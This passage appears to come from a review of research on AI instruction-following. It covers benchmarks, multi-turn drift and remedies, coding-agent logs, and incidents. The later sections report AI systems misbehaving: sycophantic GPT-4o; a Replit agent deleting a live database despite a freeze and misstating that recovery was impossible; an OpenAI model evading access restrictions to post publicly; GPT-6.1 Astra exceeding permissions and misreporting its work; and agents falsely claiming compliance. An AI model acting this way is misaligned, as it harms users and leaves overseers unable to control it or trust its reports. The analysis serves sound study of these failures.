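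In ordinary prompts, the task itself also makes instructions harder to follow. Kutomanov summarises experiments from 2026 in which Mittal combined IFEval's constraints with tasks of increasing difficulty. Compliance fell by between 2% and 21%. It fell most for requirements about the end of a reply, by up to 50%, and hardly changed for prohibitions. In the picnic email, the closing "See you there." would be at more risk than the ban on commas. When several constraints accumulated, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. This result supports restating instructions more directly than the experiments that inserted them into a model's reasoning, and anyone can repeat an instruction in a prompt.

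### From test prompts to real ones

Few people ask for a report containing 500 chosen words, but operators do write long system messages. AgentIF, a benchmark from May 2025, took 707 instructions from 50 real applications in which a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Each instruction contains 11.9 constraints on average, including conditional ones and rules about tool use. Kutomanov reports that the best model tested at the time fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. This low score is compatible with fairly good performance on each constraint, because the independence estimate gives a similar result for a model that meets about 90% of them.

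Later models scored higher on a different set of realistic instructions. On AdvancedIF, where experts wrote up to 20 criteria for each conversation, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of cases on average. This score isn't comparable with the earlier one, because the instructions differ and judge models did much of the scoring. Judge models can be very lenient with long lists of constraints. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o to score replies to prompts with ten constraints, it passed 66% of the replies, while the checkers passed 21%.

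Realistic instructions also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. An agent that breaks a twelve-part instruction may have lost track of one part, misread a condition or lacked the skill to use a tool. Harada and colleagues avoid this problem by adding constraints to the same task, and Dong and colleagues avoid it by rewording instructions without changing the requirements.

That control doesn't measure how often users run into the problem. A language model wrote the variants in IFEval++, and reliable@10 counts all ten versions equally, whether or not people would phrase a request that way. A user normally sends one version and can try another if it fails, so they may lose only a minute when one version in ten fails. An operator whose software sends thousands of differently worded requests a day will regularly get failures, and nobody will be there to rephrase the requests.

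## Stress tests: long conversations and pressure to revise

Some stress tests lengthen the conversation while keeping an instruction, such as "no commas", in force. Others keep the conversation short and have the user ask for one improvement after another.

### Fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns, where a turn is a user message and a reply. A language model extracted constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", from a large collection of real chats. The researchers then removed those that suited only a few tasks, that models usually met without being told, or that judge models often disagreed about. The simulated users are 200 invented people who ask a new everyday question each turn while the constraints carry over.

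A reply succeeds only if it meets every constraint in force at that turn. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first and last turns.

| Constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
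| One at first, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure overstates the effect of length, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. Models satisfy three constraints together less often than one, even in a single reply, as the independence estimate implies. The conversations with three constraints throughout give a better measure of the effect of length. However, adding constraints gradually seems to make them harder to follow. After the third was added, at turn 11 or 21, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had all three from the start.

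Errors by the judge model, GPT-oss-120B, also affect the comparison. When it was tested on single-turn replies that other models had written to meet or break a constraint, it failed 11.5% of the compliant replies and missed 0.7% of the violations. If its errors are independent, a reply that meets three constraints will pass all three checks only 69% of the time, compared with 88% for a reply that has one constraint and meets it. Some of the gap between one constraint and three therefore comes from the judge. A constant error rate can't explain a decline when the number of constraints stays the same, but Canaverde and colleagues tested the judge only on single-turn replies, so its error rate may be different late in a conversation.

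The constraint may also have been cut from some models' input. When a conversation was too long for a model to read at once, the software kept only the more recent part, which might not have included the first message. This can't explain the result in the last row of the table, because every constraint in force there had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

In another version, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, even after 40 turns. It then fell faster than it had at the beginning, which suggests that accuracy depends on the length of the conversation as well as the distance from the instruction. Because the replacements were new constraints, the result doesn't show that repeating an old one works equally well.

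### Six turns of "make it more novel"

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces DriftBench, which tests what happens when a user keeps asking for improvements. It has 38 research briefs from 24 fields, and each brief sets five to eight hard constraints. In an invented example, a brief limits a sleep study to 60 participants and a budget of $5,000. When the user asks for something more novel, a model might add wrist sensors for every participant without mentioning their cost.

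Kruthof collected 2,116 usable runs from seven models. In some runs the model wrote a single proposal, and in others it revised a proposal over six turns in response to requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, the software copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief in the copy. The answers never entered the original conversation, so they couldn't serve as reminders.

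The models restated the briefs almost perfectly, with an average accuracy of 97.3% at the last of these checks. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit. With a higher limit, its accuracy rose to 100%.

The main measure is the share of runs under pressure in which the model restated the brief with at least 80% accuracy but wrote a final proposal that did not fully meet every hard constraint. Kruthof calls this the knows-but-violates rate. Two judge models scored the same proposals. The last two columns use Claude Opus 4.6's scores. The change is from single proposals to proposals under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 4.

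| Model | Rate, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not fully met | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% | −0.37 |
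| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% | −0.70 |

The rates depend heavily on the judge, since GPT-5.4 scored the same runs about half a point lower than Opus. The two judges largely agreed on the effect of pressure, and their estimates of the change differed by no more than 0.18 points for any model. The rates also include departures that pressure did not cause. When GPT-5.4 was the model being tested, its adherence hardly changed under pressure, so its 7.9% rate is probably close to what it would have been without pressure.

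In a control condition, the user wrote only "Continue." at each turn, to separate the effect of the requests from that of the number of turns. Adherence was about a third of a point higher than under pressure, so the content of the requests matters. Kruthof notes that "Continue." also invites a model to elaborate and may itself be mild pressure, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the requests.

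Most departures are small. A proposal scores 4 only if it fully and explicitly meets every hard constraint. If it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, it scores 3, and a clear violation brings the score to 2 or lower. In the sleep study, leaving the sensors out of the budget would be a stretch, while budgeting $8,000 would be a violation. With Opus as the judge, 91.1% of the runs counted as departures scored 3. A run counts as a departure even if it falls short on only one constraint, so Llama can depart from the brief in 93.4% of runs while fully meeting about 85% of the constraints.

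However, the line between a stretch and a violation is uncertain. When Kruthof told a judge model to be skeptical, it scored 87.0% of such runs below 3, although this test covered only five of the models. Human raters were also stricter than the automated judge. Kruthof and three volunteers, who rated proposals without knowing which model had written them or under what conditions, found a clear violation in 30 of 109 runs. The judge flagged only five of these. Violations appeared in 7.7% of runs with single proposals, 21.4% with "Continue." and 36.6% under pressure.

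These groups were small, at 26, 14 and 41 runs, and the raters often disagreed. In one set of 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 violations and another 86. The human ratings are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The judge may have been lenient partly because it saw the model's closing checklist, which Kruthof hid from the human raters. This checklist, which the prompts asked for, did not help in finding faults. Checklists from five of the models included 229 constraints that the judge had found stretched or violated. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as a problem.

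### What forgetting can explain

One common explanation for instruction drift is attention decay. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2024), which found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. In a standard attention calculation, the weights on all earlier tokens add up to one, so the system message shares that total with every new message. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token instruction would receive 10% of it in a 500-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real attention is far from even, but the hypothesis is that the instruction's share still falls. To counter this, the 2024 paper proposed split-softmax, which changes the calculation to guarantee the system message a minimum share.

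Attention decay explains the results in *SEQUOR* fairly well. Accuracy falls as the conversation moves away from the constraint and recovers when a new constraint arrives. But Canaverde and colleagues measured compliance, not attention, so other explanations remain possible.

Attention decay explains the DriftBench results less well. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Kruthof also had Opus score every turn for two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence dropped sharply at the second turn, when the pressure began, and then levelled off. There was no such drop when the prompt was "Continue." instead. GPT-5.4's adherence stayed nearly level in both conditions. If attention decay were the main cause, adherence should have kept falling as the conversations grew longer.

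The accurate restatements show that the constraints were still available to the model, but not how much weight it gave them while writing. A question about the brief directs the model's attention to it, which a request for novelty may not do. Kruthof does not determine the cause. The model may be treating the latest request as more important than the brief, or showing the sycophancy that preference training can reward. Either cause would have to affect some models far more than others, since all seven received the same requests.

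*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account. When a user reveals a task piece by piece, a model may go wrong early and fail to recover. For example, a user might ask for a picnic invitation and mention the 15-word limit only after seeing an 80-word draft. The model might then keep trimming that draft when it would do better to start again.

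This could explain why Flash-Lite's adherence levelled off without recovering. Each turn revised the same proposal, so an unsuitable addition from the second turn could remain in every later version. The explanation fits only partly, because the model had the whole brief from the beginning. It fits *SEQUOR* poorly, because each turn there is a new question and the model has no faulty draft to keep revising.

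Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studied logic grids, schedules and seating plans whose constraints arrive over several turns. Each of the 816 test problems lasts four to ten turns, and every turn adds one to three constraints. At each turn, the model has to give a complete answer that satisfies all the constraints so far.

The software keeps a ledger, a formal list of the constraints the model has extracted from the conversation. A solver, a program that determines whether constraints can all hold at once, then checks the ledger and the answer. The ledger may contradict itself, or the answer may break a consistent ledger, for example by scheduling Bob on Tuesday when the ledger rules that out. The most accurate method reported such faults to the model and allowed up to two retries. Of the remaining errors, 98% to 100% were answers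 that broke a consistent ledger.

Kawada concludes that the models "forget" earlier commitments, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The model received the ledger with each new message, so it could still read the constraints it had extracted. Contradictions were also unlikely from the start because every problem has a solution, so a ledger could contradict itself only if the model recorded a constraint wrongly.

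The problems get harder with each turn, which may explain most of the decline. With retries, gpt-oss-120b answered 93% of problems correctly at the first turn and 40% at the tenth. If each turn's constraints carried the same independent risk of error, 93% would fall to 48% after ten turns. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B predicts a fall from 72% to 4%, and its actual accuracy at the tenth turn was 6%. Accumulating constraints could therefore produce declines of about this size without any forgetting.

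### Instructions that outlast their withdrawal

A model can also make the opposite error and keep following an instruction that the user has withdrawn. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on 67 Python programming tasks. In each conversation, the user asked for several extra helper functions and later withdrew one request. A checker then looked for the unwanted function in the final program.

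Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases with two such requests, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Occasionally the program contained the function next to a comment that it had been removed, much like the DriftBench checklists. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never made the error in about 600 cases each.

Attention decay doesn't explain this well, because the model followed the older instruction over the newer one. The error also appeared in 23.3% of cases as soon as the user withdrew the request, and it did not become detectably more common over the next eight turns. A more likely cause is that the other requests for helper functions still applied, so the model had to leave one item out of a pattern it was otherwise supposed to continue. Zhu did not test this explanation.

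The results come from Chinese-language conversations about code, and only one small model showed the problem. The scripts also contained only the user's messages, so the model had not already written the function in earlier replies. Having written it before might make the habit stronger. *SEQUOR* doesn't show how common the error is elsewhere, because it scores only constraints still in force. A model that met both the new constraint and the old one would get a full score.

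Zhu tried several remedies on Qwen3-8B in a separate experiment:

| Change to the prompt | Withdrawn function still present |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| Note that the request no longer applies | 8.7% |
| Note giving the model a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| All current requirements rewritten as one new specification | 0% |

The irrelevant note made no detectable difference, so the benefit of the second note comes from its content, not just from the extra text. That benefit is modest, and one of the statistical checks was borderline. The new specification removed the error in all 378 programs that the software could read, but the software could not read 6.0% of outputs, compared with 0.2% without the new specification. In a chat, a user could try something similar by opening a new conversation and listing only the requirements that still apply.

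### Checkpoints, reminders and steering

To test whether models broke constraints because they had forgotten them, Kruthof added checkpoints after the second and fourth turns, at which the model had to return to the brief before continuing. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 76.3% to 72.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

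Checkpoints probably helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than its overall figures suggest. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, its violation rate fell from 98.7% to 86.8%, but an output limit had cut off many of its final replies. Among complete replies, all 26 written without checkpoints departed from the brief, compared with 11 of the 20 written with them. Across all the models, human raters found violations in nearly the same share of runs with checkpoints (35.7%) as without (36.6%).

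Naming the broken constraints did not reliably help either. In another test, GPT-5.4-mini listed the constraints that each draft failed to meet. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, though the results for Sonnet, Llama and Qwen were too uncertain to rule out a benefit. Kruthof recommends checking the proposal itself against the hard constraints, because a model that can repeat the brief may still depart from it.

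Reminders may work better in longer conversations. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of ADHD talking to a friend. Four judge models rated the symptoms visible in each stretch of four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of this drop may not be a failure to follow the instruction, because a real student might also talk about other things as the conversation went on.

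The researchers compared different reminders and ways of timing them. On a fixed schedule, the model received three reminders at regular intervals. Under adaptive timing, it received one whenever its rating had moved more than about four points from its starting level. The table shows how much the reminders reduced the later rate of decline, compared with no reminders.

| Reminder | Fixed schedule | Adaptive timing |
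|---|---|---|
| Two sentences pointing back to the role | 22% | 27% |
| Full description of the role | 35% | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had changed | not tested | 87% |

Adaptive timing had no clear advantage. It also did not reduce the number of reminders, because ratings crossed the threshold so often. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than pointing back to it. In the fixed-schedule runs, ratings held roughly steady over stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches that did not. The short effect isn't surprising, since each reminder was visible only for the next reply.

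The 87% is less certain than it looks because a monitoring model wrote each new instruction using the same symptom questionnaire that the judges used to measure the result. The student may have learned to show the symptoms on the questionnaire without playing the role better in other ways. The experiment also tested only whether a model stayed in character, and the result may differ for instructions such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

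*DIAL*, short for Distilled Instruction-Adherence Levels, strengthens an instruction without repeating it in the conversation. *DIAL* (2026) starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token, one computed with the instruction in the prompt and one without it. An adherence level α combines them:

combined probability ∝ (probability without instruction)^(1−α) × (probability with instruction)^α

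At α = 1, the result is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values strengthen the instruction. Suppose a comma has a 20% chance of coming next when the prompt doesn't ban commas and a 2% chance when the prompt bans them. The chance is 6.7% at α = 0.5 and about 0.2% at α = 2.

Computing both sets of probabilities requires running the model twice for every token. *DIAL* avoids this by training a small adapter to imitate the combined probabilities. The adapter changes the model's activations at one layer as each token is processed, and the model runs at 96% to 99% of its normal speed. The adapter bases each change on the instruction and the 16 most recent positions, so the instruction doesn't compete with the whole conversation for the adapter's attention. This should help if attention decay causes drift.

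The evidence so far comes mainly from single requests. On IFEval, adding the adapter at α = 1 to ordinary prompting raised the share of fully satisfied prompts in five of six models, for example from 72.8% to 76.9% for Gemma-2-9B and from 53.4% to 65.1% for Ministral-8B. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 71.9%, and to 70.1% at α = 2. The adapter can't replace the prompt, because without the instruction in the prompt Gemma reached only 53.8% even at α = 2.

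*DIAL* also reports an advantage in multi-turn conversations, although the adapter was trained only on single-turn responses. High adherence levels can make replies less coherent. Like V-Steer, the adapter needs access to the model's internals, so in a chat product only the company running the model could offer it. The company would also have to keep the adapter's instructions up to date. Otherwise, the adapter could strengthen an instruction that the user had withdrawn.

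## Observations of deployed systems

Researchers wrote or selected the prompts in most of the experiments so far, so the results provide little evidence about what people ask for in ordinary use, or what problems they face when a model ignores an instruction. Conversation logs and incident reports can provide some of this evidence, although nobody controls the conditions and successes often go unrecorded.

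### What people ask for

For *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) collected 7,523 real requests with constraints from a public set of conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. They used only the first message of each conversation and left out requests that involved code, toxic language or languages other than English. They then kept the 10% that a language model scored as most likely to contain constraints. Because of this selection, the collection shows which kinds of constraints people set but not how common constraints are. GPT-4o split the requests into an average of 3.25 constraints each, far fewer than in AgentIF's instructions for agents.

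People most often asked the model to include or avoid something, or to emphasize a topic. The other six categories were length, format, style, persona, general quality and, least often, edits to an existing text. A program can detect a forbidden word, but not whether the first paragraph of a film review focuses on the plot, so many of the most common constraints need a judge and fall outside IFEval.

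Lior and colleagues tested 14 models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The strongest missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of requests. If failures were independent, they would have met each constraint about 90% of the time. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. DeepSeek-V3 came first in its own judging, but three other judges agreed with it on a sample of 500 requests.

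Models had the most trouble with length, especially exact word counts, followed by format, and did best on emphasis. Tests like IFEval therefore concentrate on constraints harder than the ones people set most often. Part of the difference may come from the judge, because judging emphasis is more subjective than checking length. The models ranked similarly on the two benchmarks, with a Kendall correlation above 0.82, but they ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion weights, and almost any test would rank the largest above the smallest.

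Lior and colleagues found that a model's success rate on individual constraints didn't fall as the number of constraints rose, which seems to contradict the stress tests. Harada and colleagues found that the rate did fall, but they added constraints to the same task, while Lior and colleagues compared different requests with at most eight constraints each. People who write long lists may include easier items, which would hide the effect. Some of the longest lists were also attempts to trick the model into producing harmful text, and a correct refusal would probably count as a failure.

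### Rules in a project file

Standing instructions are easier to observe in the logs of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Developers write these instructions in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md. It also warns that a missed rule may go unnoticed, because nothing in the file confirms that the agent followed it.

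Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such rules with what agents did. They linked 621 versions of these files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. A language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a checker for each instruction whose effect should be visible in the changed files. Many instructions dropped out along the way:

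| Stage | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Stated directly and possible to act on | 8,726 |
| Compliance visible in the changed files | 6,552 |
| Acceptable checker written | 4,123 |
| At least one relevant commit | about 2,050 |

The third stage excludes an instruction to run a linter, a program that checks code style, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it. The results therefore describe rules about file contents much better than rules about how the agent should work.

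Voria and colleagues found that agents followed the measurable rules more often than not, with a sharp split between rules followed consistently and rules never followed. The split is partly due to small samples, which they acknowledge. Half of the rules had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so the only possible scores for that quarter were 0% and 100%. An agent that followed a rule 70% of the time would still score 0% or 100% on three independent commits in 37% of cases. The checkers also look at the whole file after a commit rather than at what the agent changed, so an agent gets credit for a naming style the project already used.

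*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarizes several controlled tests that help explain some of the failures. In one, agents opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them. This doesn't fit any of the five causes in the opening section, because the instruction never reached the model. In another, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, obeying a rule the developer no longer wanted. A third, with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, found no detectable effect of the file's structure on compliance. Checks outside the model made a larger difference. ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md into such checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

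### What developers complain about

Another way to find failures is to look for user complaints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public. They used GPT-5.4 to search for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded almost half of these as unsupported, leaving 16,118. The table shows the share of episodes of each kind in code editors and in command-line tools. An episode can be of more than one kind.

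| Kind of episode | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The first row of the table shows a share of complaints, not a failure rate. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per user message, compared with 0.132 in code editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 2.5 broken constraints per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors. Broken constraints were therefore more frequent in editors, although they made up a larger share of complaints on the command line.

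Even these figures don't measure how often agents break instructions. One message may contain no constraints and another a dozen, and a command-line message often sets off more work. Developers also miss some violations and fix others without complaining. Calculating the true rate would require counting every instruction the agents followed, which can't be done from complaints.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards passing tests more than respecting a developer's constraints. This explanation would fit the experiments with checkable rewards, but the share would also rise if constraint violations fell more slowly than coding errors.

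Logs are even weaker evidence about causes. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of the broken constraints to "instruction-following failure", a category for cases in which the agent clearly received the instruction and didn't follow it. This label mostly restates the problem, because it doesn't separate a misreading from a conflict with another goal, and researchers can't reword a logged request and try again. The cause couldn't be determined in 27% of all episodes, so the low share attributed to lost context (4.3%) isn't strong evidence that instruction drift is rare. Two human experts agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample.

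The logs are more informative about consequences. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the software was not damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent acting without authorization, for example by finalizing a release or deleting unsaved work. This number is low partly because developers were watching. In episodes where the log showed that the problem was fixed, the agent fixed it unprompted only 3% of the time and after a complaint 91% of the time.

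Some agents also falsely reported meeting a constraint, much as models in DriftBench passed their own faulty proposals on checklists. Of the episodes with a false report, 28% also involved a broken constraint.

Developers who publish their logs may not be typical, and the group changes quickly. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection that supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, grew from 205 projects in April 2026 to 707 in September. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. The agents may have improved, or the newer users may have had different tasks. *Wink* (2026) reviews sessions that users marked with a "Dislike" button, which can catch dissatisfaction that users never express in the conversation. However, its category for ignored instructions also includes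 excessive explanation and editing, so its results can't be compared directly with the table above.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

Incident reports give more detail about single failures than logs do. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour went against OpenAI's own *Model Spec*, which discourages sycophancy, but it didn't necessarily break any user's instruction.

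OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several changes that may have contributed to sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This fits one of the five causes, in which a model puts another goal, here pleasing the user, ahead of the instruction. It also resembles over-optimization of a measured reward, in this case users' ratings.

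OpenAI's tests of the update had looked good, but its standard evaluations did not measure sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. However, OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

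The sycophancy problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the earlier model the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI also promised changes to training and system prompts.

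It is uncertain how much each change contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the new reward. It also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted data from his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

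The agent may have prioritized fixing an apparent fault over the freeze, or it may have lost track of the freeze during a long session. When Lemkin asked why, the agent said it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of an error without any record of what caused it. The agent also said the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin then restored it.

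Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Neither change depends on the model obeying a freeze. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, which aren't enough to reconstruct what the model had in its input when it deleted the data.

### A pull request on GitHub

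The third case involved a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI was using internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to a project on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so.

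The model seemed to be following an instruction in the contest's text, which didn't outrank OpenAI's own instruction, so this was the kind of error that conflict tests measure. The error was more serious because the model persisted, whereas earlier models that tried to submit the result gave up when the restrictions stopped them.

Forgetting could also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training to address this kept the model aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model still remembered the Slack instruction when it submitted its result, so the evidence doesn't show whether the model forgot that instruction or chose wrongly between two instructions.

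OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did no great harm because the method was useful, but it shows why a public post is hard to undo.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource was missing and connected to other machines without a good reason.

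OpenAI reports no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It doesn't give the number of runs or failures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The replays also couldn't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and the model might have behaved differently on a second attempt even without the new safeguards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The fourth case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 for long tasks with little human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

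In internal tests, a new OpenAI model sometimes exceeded the limits on what it had permission to do, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It sometimes continued with a task without asking the user first, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects.

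The most likely of the five causes is again a competing goal, here finishing the task. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A reward for finishing difficult tasks could reduce laziness and also make a model more likely to exceed its scope, but OpenAI hasn't said that this happened. The model may also have misread the limits of its permission, since few users list everything an agent may and may not do.

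OpenAI responded by withholding the model and working on the safety of later ones. The original report didn't name the two evaluations on which the model did worse, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without those names or any scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded its scope in one run in ten or one in a thousand. The case is easy to confuse with another described in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI said that this model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra.

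Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. In simulations, it was more likely than either of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Because the attacks were simulated, the tests don't show how often the model exceeds its scope in ordinary work.
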